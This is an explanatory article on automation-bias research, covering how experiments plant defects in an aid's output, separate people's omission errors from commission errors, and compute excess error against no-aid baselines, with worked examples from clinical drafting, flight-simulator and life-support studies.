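# Omission and commission errors in automation-bias studies that plant defects

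## What are omission errors, commission errors and seeded defects?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It arises where a machine does part of the work and a person makes the final decision, as in cockpits, control rooms, hospital prescribing, and now offices where someone signs off on text drafted by a language model. Psychologists who study it count two kinds of mistake, omission errors and commission errors, and usually provoke both deliberately by planting faults in the machine's output.

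Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin messages a doctor to ask how to take metronidazole, an antibiotic the doctor has just prescribed. A language model in the record system drafts the reply. If the draft gives twice the prescribed dose and the doctor sends it, that is a commission error, because the doctor accepted something wrong despite having the prescription to check. Now suppose the dose is right, but the draft doesn't warn that metronidazole strengthens the effect of warfarin and that the patient needs a blood test. The doctor knows this and would have written it unprompted, so sending the draft unchanged is an omission error.

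The case is realistic. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on language models that draft such replies. Some took place in live record systems, where few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. Biro and colleagues tested a similar case in 2025. According to PcMED Project's summary of their study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained false statements or harmful omissions. On average, a physician let two thirds of the faulty drafts through, and only one of the 20 addressed all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports from the same study that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited.

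### The two errors, and automation complacency

The terms come from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots and students in flight simulations in the 1990s. They defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental short cut. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) used the same wording in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which describes their experiment with medical students. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, gives the group's definitions of the two errors. In an omission error, people "fail to notice a problem because an automated aid fails to detect it". In a commission error, they "follow an automated directive or warning" without checking it against the other information they have, or even though that information contradicts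 it.

The "because" in the first definition is a causal claim. People also miss things when they work without an aid. A doctor who had never heard of the interaction with warfarin would have left the warning out of a reply written from scratch, and the omission would reflect a gap in knowledge rather than automation bias. A careful experiment therefore includes a no-aid control, in which people do the same task without the aid. The word "notice" can also be interpreted in more than one way. In Skitka's flight task, a participant who pressed the wrong button at an event that the aid had not announced did not score an omission error, because she had at least seen the event. Scoring by outcome alone would have counted her response as an omission error.

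The definition of a commission error instead requires that better information be within reach. If the doctor had no access to the prescription and no way to look up the dose, sending the wrong dose would not be a commission error. When the information is available, the error counts whether the person never looks at it or looks at it and follows the aid anyway. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which some people had called up all the information they needed to recognize that the aid was wrong, but still followed it. The literature calls this "looking but not seeing". An error count alone cannot separate these two kinds of mistake, though they seem to call for different remedies.

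Automation complacency is closely related to automation bias. It means watching a machine too little, usually because it has worked well so far, and researchers infer it when people spot fewer malfunctions with the automation running than they do by hand. Complacency mainly concerns monitoring, while automation bias concerns decisions made with the help of an aid. How distinct the two are is debatable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and treated complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to errors made when the aid gives wrong advice, and complacency to errors made when it gives none. Under their scheme, the doctor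 who sends the double dose shows automation bias and the doctor who sends the reply without the warning shows complacency, whereas Mosier and Skitka's scheme classes both as automation bias.

This disagreement is mostly about labels, since both schemes separate the same two failures, but it means that a figure for "automation bias" may cover only one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term broadly, as over-reliance on automated outputs together with a discounting of contradictory information, and does not divide it into omission and commission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, had participants make their own identification before showing them an AI system's recommendation. It coded a switch to a wrong recommendation, which is a commission error, as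 automation bias. The paper acknowledges that the design left no room for omission errors, because participants had no chance to correct anything before a recommendation appeared.

### Acting and not acting

A person makes a commission error by following wrong output, and an omission error by missing a problem because the system gave no output about it. The terms have different meanings in law and ethics, where a commission is an act and an omission is a failure to act, though the two usages seem to match in the inbox case.

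Lyell and colleagues' prescribing task reverses the ordinary meanings of "omission" and "commission". Their simulated system sometimes raised a false alert about a medicine that was safe for the patient. A student who believed the alert and didn't prescribe the medicine made a commission error. At other times the system gave no alert about a medicine that was dangerous for the patient, and a student who then prescribed it made an omission error.

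In simulator studies by Skitka's group, the aid's wrong directives always told people to do something, while the gauges generally implied that they should do nothing, or something else. Participants who seemed to defer to the computer might therefore have just preferred to act when uncertain. To separate these explanations, Skitka wrote a scenario about a car with an on-board computer. Half of the participants read that the computer reported an overheating engine and advised stopping at once, while the gauges were normal. The other half read that the gauges showed the engine overheating, but the computer reported no problem, even when the driver asked it to check every engine function. A participant in this second group who trusts the computer keeps driving, which is a commission error by inaction if the gauges are right.

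The car case also shows that omission and commission errors can be hard to tell apart. A computer that gives no warning about a hot engine sets up an omission error, and one that displays "no problem" sets up a commission error, but the driver does the same thing and ruins the engine in both cases. The same difficulty arises throughout drafted text. A reply to the patient on warfarin might leave out the warning, or it might say "This antibiotic is safe with your other medicines". The patient goes without the blood test either way, but the second draft contains a false statement that the doctor could have checked.

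### The person's error and the defect in the output

So far "omission" and "commission" have described what a person does, but many recent papers on language models use the words for faults in the output, whether or not anybody relies on it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes to test whether a language model can find faults in them. They removed a fact from one note to make an omission pair, and added or altered a fact to make a commission pair. An altered fact could count as either, since a wrong dose is also a missing right dose, but they class it as a commission. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the answers of six language models for "omission harm" and "commission harm" with no doctor in the loop. On its scale, mean omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across the models, and mean commission harm was below 0.5 for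 four of the six.

To keep the two apart, the words below have fixed meanings. An omission error or a commission error is something a person makes. An omission defect is a place in the output where something that should be there is missing, and a commission defect is something false, altered or invented in it. The two often go together, but a defect only gives somebody an opportunity to err:

| What the aid puts out | Defect in the output | What the doctor does | The doctor's error |
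|---|---|---|---|
| A draft with double the dose | Commission defect | Sends it | Commission error |
| A draft without the warfarin warning | Omission defect | Sends it | Omission error |
| A draft without the warfarin warning | Omission defect | Adds the warning, then sends it | None |
| A false alert on a safe drug | Commission defect | Withholds the drug | Commission error |
| No alert on a harmful drug | Omission defect | Prescribes the drug | Omission error |
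| A sound draft | None | Reports a mistake in it | A false alarm |

Readers who mix up the two senses will misread the numbers. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compared 30 models and found that omissions outnumbered errors in the answers of 29 of them. The balance depended heavily on the stage of care. In the initial work-up, the models left out a needed decision in 33.4% of cases and made a wrong one in 0.3%. In staging, which establishes how far the cancer has spread, the figures were 3.1% and 48.2%. These defect rates give some idea of what an oncologist would have to catch, but they don't measure how much of it an oncologist would catch.

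Other recent work still uses the terms for a person's errors. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of how people edit scientific text written by a model, describes a commission error as accepting incorrect generated information and an omission error as failing to notice problems that the AI missed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) applies Mosier's vocabulary to an AI agent instead of a person. The agent first commits to a reading of a medical image, then receives a falsified finding, and it makes a commission error if it abandons a correct reading. The rates in the experiments on pilots, plant operators, prescribers and radiologists measure human error, while those in studies where an AI reviewer does the checking measure how often it detects defects.

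### Why experimenters plant defects

A seeded defect is a flaw that the experimenter deliberately puts into the aid's output. If researchers instead watch people work with a real aid and wait for it to fail, somebody has to decide afterward what the right output would have been, which is difficult. Fox and colleagues looked at two public collections that pair medical consultations with reference notes by clinicians, the usual standard for judging generated notes. They checked 98 of the notes against the transcripts of their consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their criteria were strict, since a concise note may properly leave out some of what a patient mentioned. Still, a researcher who scored doctors against those notes would often mark them wrong when they were right.

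Researchers who plant a defect know from the start where it is and what it is. Fox and colleagues first listed the facts that a transcript establishes, repaired the reference note to match the list, and only then removed or changed one fact. They kept the repaired note as a clean twin, the same text without the defect, so any complaint about that fact in the twin is a false alarm. Lyell and colleagues were similarly careful with their prescribing errors. Each of their nine scenarios contained one medicine that the patient should not have under any circumstances, so nobody could defend a missed error as a reasonable clinical judgement. A clinical pharmacist independently graded the danger, rating one error potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

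With an alerting aid of this kind, the experimenter plants a hazard in the patient's case and also keeps the aid from warning about it. In a drafted letter, deleting one sentence does both. This makes letters easier to tamper with, but it also makes it less obvious that the missing sentence was needed.

Seeding defects also lets experimenters set how often the aid fails. In Skitka's first study, the aid covered 100 events. It gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong directive for another six, so it was right 88% of the time. Because Skitka had set these figures, she could compare them with what participants believed. Participants underestimated the aid, which announced 94% of events, while their average estimate was about 81%. The chosen rate need not resemble the rate in any clinic. Biro and colleagues used four faulty drafts in 18, which is a convenient number for an experiment. Such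 a study measures how people handle a defect once it is in front of them. Experimenters can also control when the aid fails. Wickens and colleagues did this to study the first failure after a run of correct advice, which would be very hard to observe in ordinary work.

Finally, planting defects lets researchers give every participant the same failures. Real aids fail at different moments for different people, on easy cases and hard ones, so a comparison between two people reflects their cases as much as their vigilance. Skitka gave everyone who had the aid the same twelve failures, spread over three types of event, and told them beforehand that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Participants without an aid faced the same six events that the aid failed to announce for the others.

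## How does an experiment tell the two errors apart?

To count both errors, an experimenter has to control two things separately: whether a problem exists, and whether the aid reports one. Suppose a program scans prescriptions and raises an alert when it finds a dangerous combination of medicines. Crossing the two gives four kinds of case:

| | The program raises an alert | The program raises no alert |
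|---|---|---|
| **The combination is dangerous** | Correct alert | Missed danger: an opportunity for an omission error |
| **The combination is safe** | False alert: an opportunity for a commission error | Correct silence |

Doctors can still make mistakes when the program is right. A doctor who overrides a correct alert exposes the patient to the same danger as one who makes an omission error, but she relied on the program too little, not too much. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios. Lyell and colleagues call these omission errors too, so anyone comparing studies has to separate them from the misses that occurred when the program gave no alert.

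In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) included all four cells in a mine-hunting task. Seventy people from a university community looked at sonar images of the seabed and clicked on any mine they saw. The researchers had inserted artificial mines into half of the images. In two blocks of 100 images, a recognition system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It missed 11 of the 50 mines and raised 6 false alarms on the 50 empty images on one setting, and missed 5 and raised 12 false alarms on the other.

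The system was right on 83 of 100 images on both settings, but the first setting gave participants nearly twice as many opportunities for omission as for commission, and the second did the reverse. Comparing the two kinds of error therefore requires dividing each count by the number of opportunities for that error. A participant who made five errors of each kind on the first setting would have an omission rate of 45% (5 of 11) and a commission rate of 83% (5 of 6).

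### Excess error

These raw rates still include mistakes that people would have made without the aid. Subtracting the error rate in the no-aid control leaves the excess error, the part that the faulty aid accounts for:

Excess omission = P(miss | aid silent) − P(miss | no aid)

Excess commission = P(wrong action | false cue) − P(same action | no aid)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(miss | aid silent) is the probability that a person misses a problem when the aid raises no alert about it.

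In a made-up study, one hundred doctors use the prescription program, and another hundred handle the same cases without it. In the first case, the combination of medicines is dangerous and the program raises no alert. In the second, the combination is safe but the program raises an alert, and some doctors cancel one of the medicines.

| Made-up study | With the faulty program | Without the program | Excess error |
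|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous combination | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 points |
| Cancelled a safe medicine | 55 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 50 points |

The false alert changed far more decisions than the missing one did, even though omission errors had the higher raw rate, at 80% against 55%. Most of the doctors who missed the danger would have missed it anyway, whereas hardly anyone cancels a safe medicine unprompted. Real data can show the same pattern. In the study by Lyell and colleagues, students without alerts prescribed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios and withheld the safe one in only 7.4%. With faulty alerts, omission errors were more common than commission errors, but commission errors had the larger excess over the rate without alerts.

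Excess error also has a weakness, because a high baseline limits how many errors the aid can add. In the made-up study, 60 doctors miss the danger unaided, so a silent program could add at most 40 errors. It adds 20, or 50% of the maximum. The false alert could add 95 errors and adds 50, or 53%. By this measure, the two failures mislead people about equally often, assuming a faulty program never prevents an error that a doctor would have made alone. I wouldn't treat any one of these rankings as the correct one, since they measure different things.

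The subtraction is fair only if the aided and unaided cases are equally hard. In the second experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people received automated advice on steering ships clear of each other. The researchers made the advice wrong more often on harder problems, as they thought it would be in practice. If they had compared the error rate after wrong advice with the average error rate of unaided people, they would have attributed some errors to the aid that were due to the harder problems. Lyell and colleagues avoided this by randomly allocating their nine scenarios to the conditions.

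Practice can distort the baseline as well. Knocton and colleagues' participants were right on 70% of the images in their first block without the system and 84% in a later one. With the system, they scored 81% and 82%. The system seems to improve accuracy by more than ten points compared with the first unaided block, but to reduce it slightly compared with the later one. An experimenter who measures unaided performance only at the start will tend to overestimate the baseline errors and so underestimate the excess.

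### The baseline problem for commission errors

A no-aid baseline is easy to collect for omission errors but impossible for commission errors, because participants without an aid have nothing to follow. Skitka wrote of the 1990s flight task that commission errors are "only logically possible" with an aid, and so reported them without a no-aid comparison.

An experiment can avoid this problem by defining the error by the action, not its cause. Students working without the aid can't follow a false alert, but they can still withhold a safe medicine, and in Lyell and colleagues' control scenarios this happened 24 times in 324. Some of these students presumably misjudged the medicine, while others may have forgotten to enter it. Over the whole experiment, students failed 169 times to prescribe a medicine that had nothing to do with the planted errors. Slips like these also happen when a false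 alert is on the screen, and without a baseline they would be counted as automation bias.

The baseline matters more when fewer wrong actions are available. If a drafted reply gives exactly twice the prescribed dose, few doctors would have written that number by accident, so the baseline is close to zero and the excess is almost the same as the raw rate. If the aid only labels an aircraft friendly or hostile, somebody who guesses will agree with a wrong label half the time. Raw commission rates from these two kinds of task therefore aren't comparable.

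Another comparison replaces the aid with a person who gives the same wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians identical wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The label made no difference to the clinicians' accuracy. A no-aid control is still needed to show whether the advice did harm, but this comparison helps test whether the harm has anything to do with automation. A large excess commission error could just mean that people tend to follow advice and would have followed a colleague's as readily.

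### Choices that change the result

Two studies can both use the four cells and a proper baseline and still get very different rates.

Laboratory error rates may be too low for the workplace, partly because the aids in experiments fail often. Experimenters need plenty of opportunities for error, so they tend to make failures frequent. The system in the mine-hunting task failed on 17% of images. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. An aid that fails this often may keep people more alert than one that fails once a month. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the aid was less reliable, though still fewer than people working without one.

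The mix of an aid's failures also matters, because a change in its threshold can raise one human error and lower the other while its overall reliability stays the same. When Knocton and colleagues' system drew no rectangle, 20% of the images contained a mine on the first setting (11 of 55) and 12% on the second (5 of 43). When it drew one, 13% of the images contained no mine on the first setting (6 of 45) and 21% on the second (12 of 57). On the second setting, a sensible participant would therefore trust the system more when it drew no rectangle and less when it drew one.

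Experimenters also decide when the aid first fails. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a study of a military decision task, participants worked through 50 trials alone, then 50 with an aid that was always right, and then 200 in which the aid was wrong 20% of the time. Dratsch and colleagues also began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. Lyell and colleagues randomized the order instead, so some students could get a faulty alert in their first scenario with the program.

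The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behavior, and someone who has noticed the aid make a mistake will probably watch it more closely afterward. An average over many failures may therefore understate the effect of the first one, which is the case Wickens and colleagues chose to study. Each participant has only one first failure, so to compare the two errors at that point without one affecting the other, the experimenter has to show some participants a missing alert first and others a false alert.

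Most experimenters warn participants that the aid can fail, but the warnings differ. Lyell and colleagues told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and that they should always check them. Knocton and colleagues told half of their participants how many false alarms to expect. The uninformed half reported mines more readily when the system raised more false alarms, although the number of mines was the same. The informed half barely changed. A study that tested only one of these groups would have reached a different conclusion about how far people copy the system.

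Warnings can also have mixed effects on checking itself. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, participants who knew about possible system errors clicked on one set of detailed information an average of 22 times, compared with 12 in the control group, but spent about half as long as the control group on another level of information. Results varied widely within each group, so neither figure is very firm, but a researcher who recorded only clicks could have formed the opposite impression from one who recorded only time.

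A warning is of little use if people can't check the aid's answer, and the definition of a commission error requires that they can. If a person is right 70% of the time, the aid is right 90% of the time, and there is nothing to check its answer against, the person does best to accept it, and will then be wrong whenever the aid is wrong. Lyell and colleagues gave students a standard drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screens and from the alerts, and told them to believe the reference if it contradicted an alert.

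Even so, the same reference doesn't make the two errors equally easy to avoid. A false alert names the medicine to look up, but when an alert is missing, the student has to check the whole list, which had three medicines in the simpler scenarios and eight in the longer ones. Eight medicines make 28 pairs that could interact. The longer lists didn't produce significantly more omission errors, so the extra work may not have mattered much here. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. If finding the omission defects in a study takes longer than checking the commission defects, the extra effort may explain part of the difference between the two error rates.

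Another choice is whether participants judge the case before they see the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They counted automation bias when an expert had been right alone and then accepted inaccurate advice, and found a rate of about 7%. This is clearly a commission error, since the expert had shown that she could get the case right. However, experts don't always give the same estimate when they look at an image twice, and without a second unaided reading to compare, some of the 7% could be ordinary inconsistency.

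Judging first also removes the opportunity for an omission error. The expert has already searched the image before she sees the AI's output, so she can't skip the search because the AI flagged nothing. For the same reason, judging first is a possible remedy for omission errors. A design that asks for a full judgement in advance can measure how often people abandon a correct answer, but not how often they rely on the AI instead of searching.

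Finally, researchers have to decide how to score a partial response. Lyell and colleagues told students to leave out any medicine they thought was an error, but didn't count an omission error if a student instead reduced a harmful dose to a safe one. Knocton and colleagues credited participants with finding a mine only if they clicked within a 50-pixel square around it, so someone who suspected a mine but clicked outside the square got no credit. In the case of the patient on warfarin, if a doctor added "call us if you notice any bleeding" to the draft but didn't mention the blood test, only a strict scorer would record an omission error.

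For commission errors with numbers, there is a measure that avoids this all-or-nothing choice. Rosbach and colleagues describe the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40% tumor cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 55%, the weight she gave the advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice. It also has no counterpart for omission errors, because when the aid gives no advice, she has no number to move toward.

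### The West Point study

The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* shows what a judge-first design does and does not measure. Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin compared 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. To make the groups similar, they restricted the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

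Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then saw a recommendation labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and kept their first answer or switched. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, because the harder ones hid a feature, so nobody could have verified the advice.

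In the researchers' main count, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but these percentages include trials in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. Their regression uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. It gives rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The public made the error about twice as often on either count, but only the regression figures measure the rate per opportunity for error.

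Even those rates may be too low, because a participant whose first answer was already wrong can't switch to the wrong answer. The paper describes limiting the analysis to trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But its totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are almost exactly what one would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include trials in which the two agreed. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, while cadets identified 77%. If many of the public started out wrong, the rate among those who started out right would be well above 18.2%.

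The study also has no baseline for how often people switch answers without advice. In the control trials, participants learned that their team couldn't reach them, and the task moved on without asking for a second answer. Some people would presumably change their minds if asked again, especially after seeing an aircraft for only seven seconds, and their switches can't be separated from those caused by advice. The comparison with a human analyst is a partial substitute. Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the analyst, although that comparison mixes right and wrong advice. Much of what the study calls automation bias may be a willingness to take advice from anyone.

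The missing second answer is also the researchers' reason for not scoring omission errors. Asking for one in the control trials would have helped, but I doubt it would have been enough. Participants had to classify every aircraft and had seen the message that the team was out of reach, so they knew not to expect help and couldn't have taken the AI's silence as a sign that all was well. Wrong advice in this task is always a false statement, whether the AI calls a friendly aircraft hostile or a hostile one friendly. Testing for omission errors would need a different task, such as one in which the AI marks hostile aircraft on a full screen but leaves one unmarked.

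## What did the flight-simulator and process-control experiments find?

Participants in the West Point task could not make omission errors. In the 1990s, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had used a task in which the same people could make both kinds of error, and had included a group without an aid. As Skitka describes it, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. If they didn't respond, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

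Half of the students had an automated monitor that announced the events and indicated which button to press. The table separates the monitor's twelve planted failures from the events it handled correctly.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
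| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, and students without it missed 3% of them. The excess omission rate is therefore about 38 percentage points, and hardly any of the aided group's misses would have happened without the aid. The printed statistics imply that this comparison covered 64 participants, not 80, and Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the six events as 65%, although an average of 2.44 misses implies 59%. Neither discrepancy is large enough to undermine the result.

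The aid still helped on balance. Its users lost about six correct responses where it failed and gained about eleven where it worked. The real benefit may have been larger, because the unaided total of 83.68 seems too high. It implies that unaided students got almost all of the twelve "failure" events right, but only 82% of the other 88. Skitka probably counted a failure event as correct unless the student made the error in question, and students without an aid couldn't make a commission error.

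The error counts are a poor basis for ranking the two errors, even though the same students had six opportunities for each and averaged 3.92 commission errors and 2.44 omission errors. Commission errors have no baseline here, and Skitka scored omission errors leniently, since pressing any button at an unannounced event counted as a response. The opportunities also weren't equally conspicuous. A directive appeared on the screen and required a response, whereas students had ten seconds to notice an unannounced gauge while busy with a joystick. If the gauges had stayed red for a minute, students would probably have made fewer omission errors, so the ranking depends partly on the display.

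Students also varied widely around these averages. Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all six. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. Skitka also writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and finds this contradictory. But she labels the measure in her table as the percentage of events on which students thought the aid had failed, and the correlations are negative. If the label is right, students who thought the aid had failed more often made fewer errors, and there is no contradiction.

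### Professional pilots

Students may defer to an aid because they have little skill of their own, but experiments also found omission and commission errors among pilots, who are highly skilled.

In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots a simulated engine fire in which an electronic checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that wasn't burning. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75% of the pilots using it shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist. The paper group provides the baseline that the student task lacked, so the excess commission rate is 50 percentage points.

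In a later study, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested professional pilots in a simulator with a highly automated cockpit. Pilots often missed failures that the automation didn't announce. They also tended to shut down a healthy engine when a false message reported a fire. When the researchers asked the pilots how they had reached their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" further signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

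A pilot with one of these false memories might have looked at the engine instruments and seen what she expected to see, or she might not have looked at all and later filled the gap with what a fire normally looks like. Researchers can't tell from an interview which happened, so to learn why people follow wrong output, they need an independent record of what each person looked at.

How much the aid does also seems to matter. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on in-flight icing of the wings or tailplane. One aid told pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both improved decisions when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than pilots without any aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the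 advice didn't fit. Performance fell further with the aid that recommended a response than with the one that only located the ice.

### Not looking, discounting, or preferring to act

Skitka also tested whether people who follow a computer's wrong directive look at the gauges but believe the computer, or never look at the gauges. She used the car scenario from her test for a preference for action and two others, about an airplane and a nuclear power plant. Students read what the computer reported, what the gauges showed and how reliable each was, so they all had the gauge readings. If they still favored the computer, they must have been discounting the gauges.

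In the airplane scenario, modelled on the 1992 experiment, the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Seventy students each decided 18 times which engine to shut down. The stated reliability of the two sources and the distance to the nearest airport varied between decisions. Students generally followed the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Across all three scenarios, they sided with the computer in about half of their choices.

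Individual students were less even-handed than the averages. In the airplane scenario, the most common patterns were siding with the computer or with the gauges about two thirds of the time. Personality tests did little to explain which one a student favored. In each scenario, one trait correlated weakly with a preference for the computer, but the trait was different each time: closed-mindedness, then intolerance of ambiguity, then a liking for order. When researchers test that many traits, a few correlations of this size are likely to appear by chance.

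The car and power plant scenarios gave much clearer evidence of a preference for action. In the power plant, either the computer or the gauges indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed, while the other indicated that all was well. Students chose to shut down 68% of the time when the computer indicated it and 69% when the gauges did (percentages converted from Skitka's scores), so they were favoring the shutdown more than either source. The preference was stronger when a wrong decision to keep running could release radioactivity. In the car, students leaned toward pulling over only in a safe neighborhood.

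Skitka concluded that people in the flight task followed wrong directives mainly because they hadn't checked the gauges. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on ruling out other explanations. In the scenarios, students only had to compare two printed reliabilities, whereas in the flight task they had to remember while steering that the gauges were always right. Some of the 3.92 commission errors may also reflect the preference for action. The scenarios can't rule out that some students looked at the gauge but failed to take in what it showed.

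### A simulated life-support system

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something went wrong with the oxygen or nitrogen supply, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and send the right repair order. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer logged every reading the student opened. Two to four readings were enough to check most diagnoses. The hardest diagnoses also required the student to adjust the system and watch what happened.

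One group of 14 students diagnosed every fault by hand. Three more groups of 14 had an aid that displayed a diagnosis. The aid did only that for one group. For another, it also listed the steps to take, and for the last, it carried out those steps as soon as the student confirmed. The researchers warned all the aided students to check each diagnosis before acting on it. In the main experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and the next one incorrectly.

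Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 working by hand, one (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault. The excess commission rate is about 36 percentage points, on a task clearly within the students' ability.

The amount of automation made no significant difference to this error. Six students accepted the wrong diagnosis with the simplest aid, seven with the one that listed the steps, and five with the one that carried them out. With only 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect like the one in the icing study. The most automated aid did change other behavior. Its users sent the correct repair order after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other aided groups, although the diagnosis on the screen was the same. On the hardest faults, they more often skipped the adjustments needed to confirm the diagnosis. When the researchers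 removed the aids for a final block, these students kept the oxygen level in range slightly less well than at the start, while the other aided groups had improved.

Evidence from related tasks is mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite a military decision task in which wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a specific decision. They also cite an earlier study with a similar life-support simulation, in which people spent more time checking an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it. The waiting period for a veto was fixed, though, so they had time to check and gained nothing by hurrying.

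### People who looked and still erred

The click records show that failing to check the readings explains less than half of the commission errors. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Students who rejected the diagnosis hadn't opened significantly more readings than those who accepted it.

While the aid was right, the students who would later catch its mistake and those who would miss it spent about the same time on each reading, so a supervisor watching how thoroughly they checked the correct diagnoses couldn't have told who would miss the wrong one. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, while the others kept their usual pace. The students who slowed down had probably already noticed that something didn't fit, so this difference doesn't show that slower reading prevents errors.

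To learn what participants were thinking, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and the most automated aid. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. They asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown, then compared the answers with the log.

| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | First experiment | Second experiment |
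|---|---|---|
| Had not opened every reading they needed | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened every reading they needed | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |

Four of the five students in the second experiment who had opened everything couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, but it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who caught the mistake couldn't recall all the readings they needed.

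These students' answers resemble the pilots' memories of a fire that never happened, except that we know from the log that the students had opened the relevant reading. Manzey and colleagues infer that the students looked without paying attention. They consider it unlikely that the students misread the numbers to fit the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the contradiction was unmistakable. But a student would answer "normal" whether she paid no attention to the nitrogen flow and then guessed, or misread the number to fit the diagnosis. A question about something the diagnosis didn't predict would help, since nobody could guess the answer from the diagnosis. The comparison with the 77 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who has just caught a contradiction has a good reason to remember it.

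### The effect of seeing the aid fail

The second experiment also tested how experience with the aid affects the error. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start, and the other half saw no failure until the end. Within each half, some got five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and the rest got 20.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
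|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 accepted it | 0 of 22 accepted it |
| 20 | 3 of 22 accepted it | 2 of 22 accepted it |

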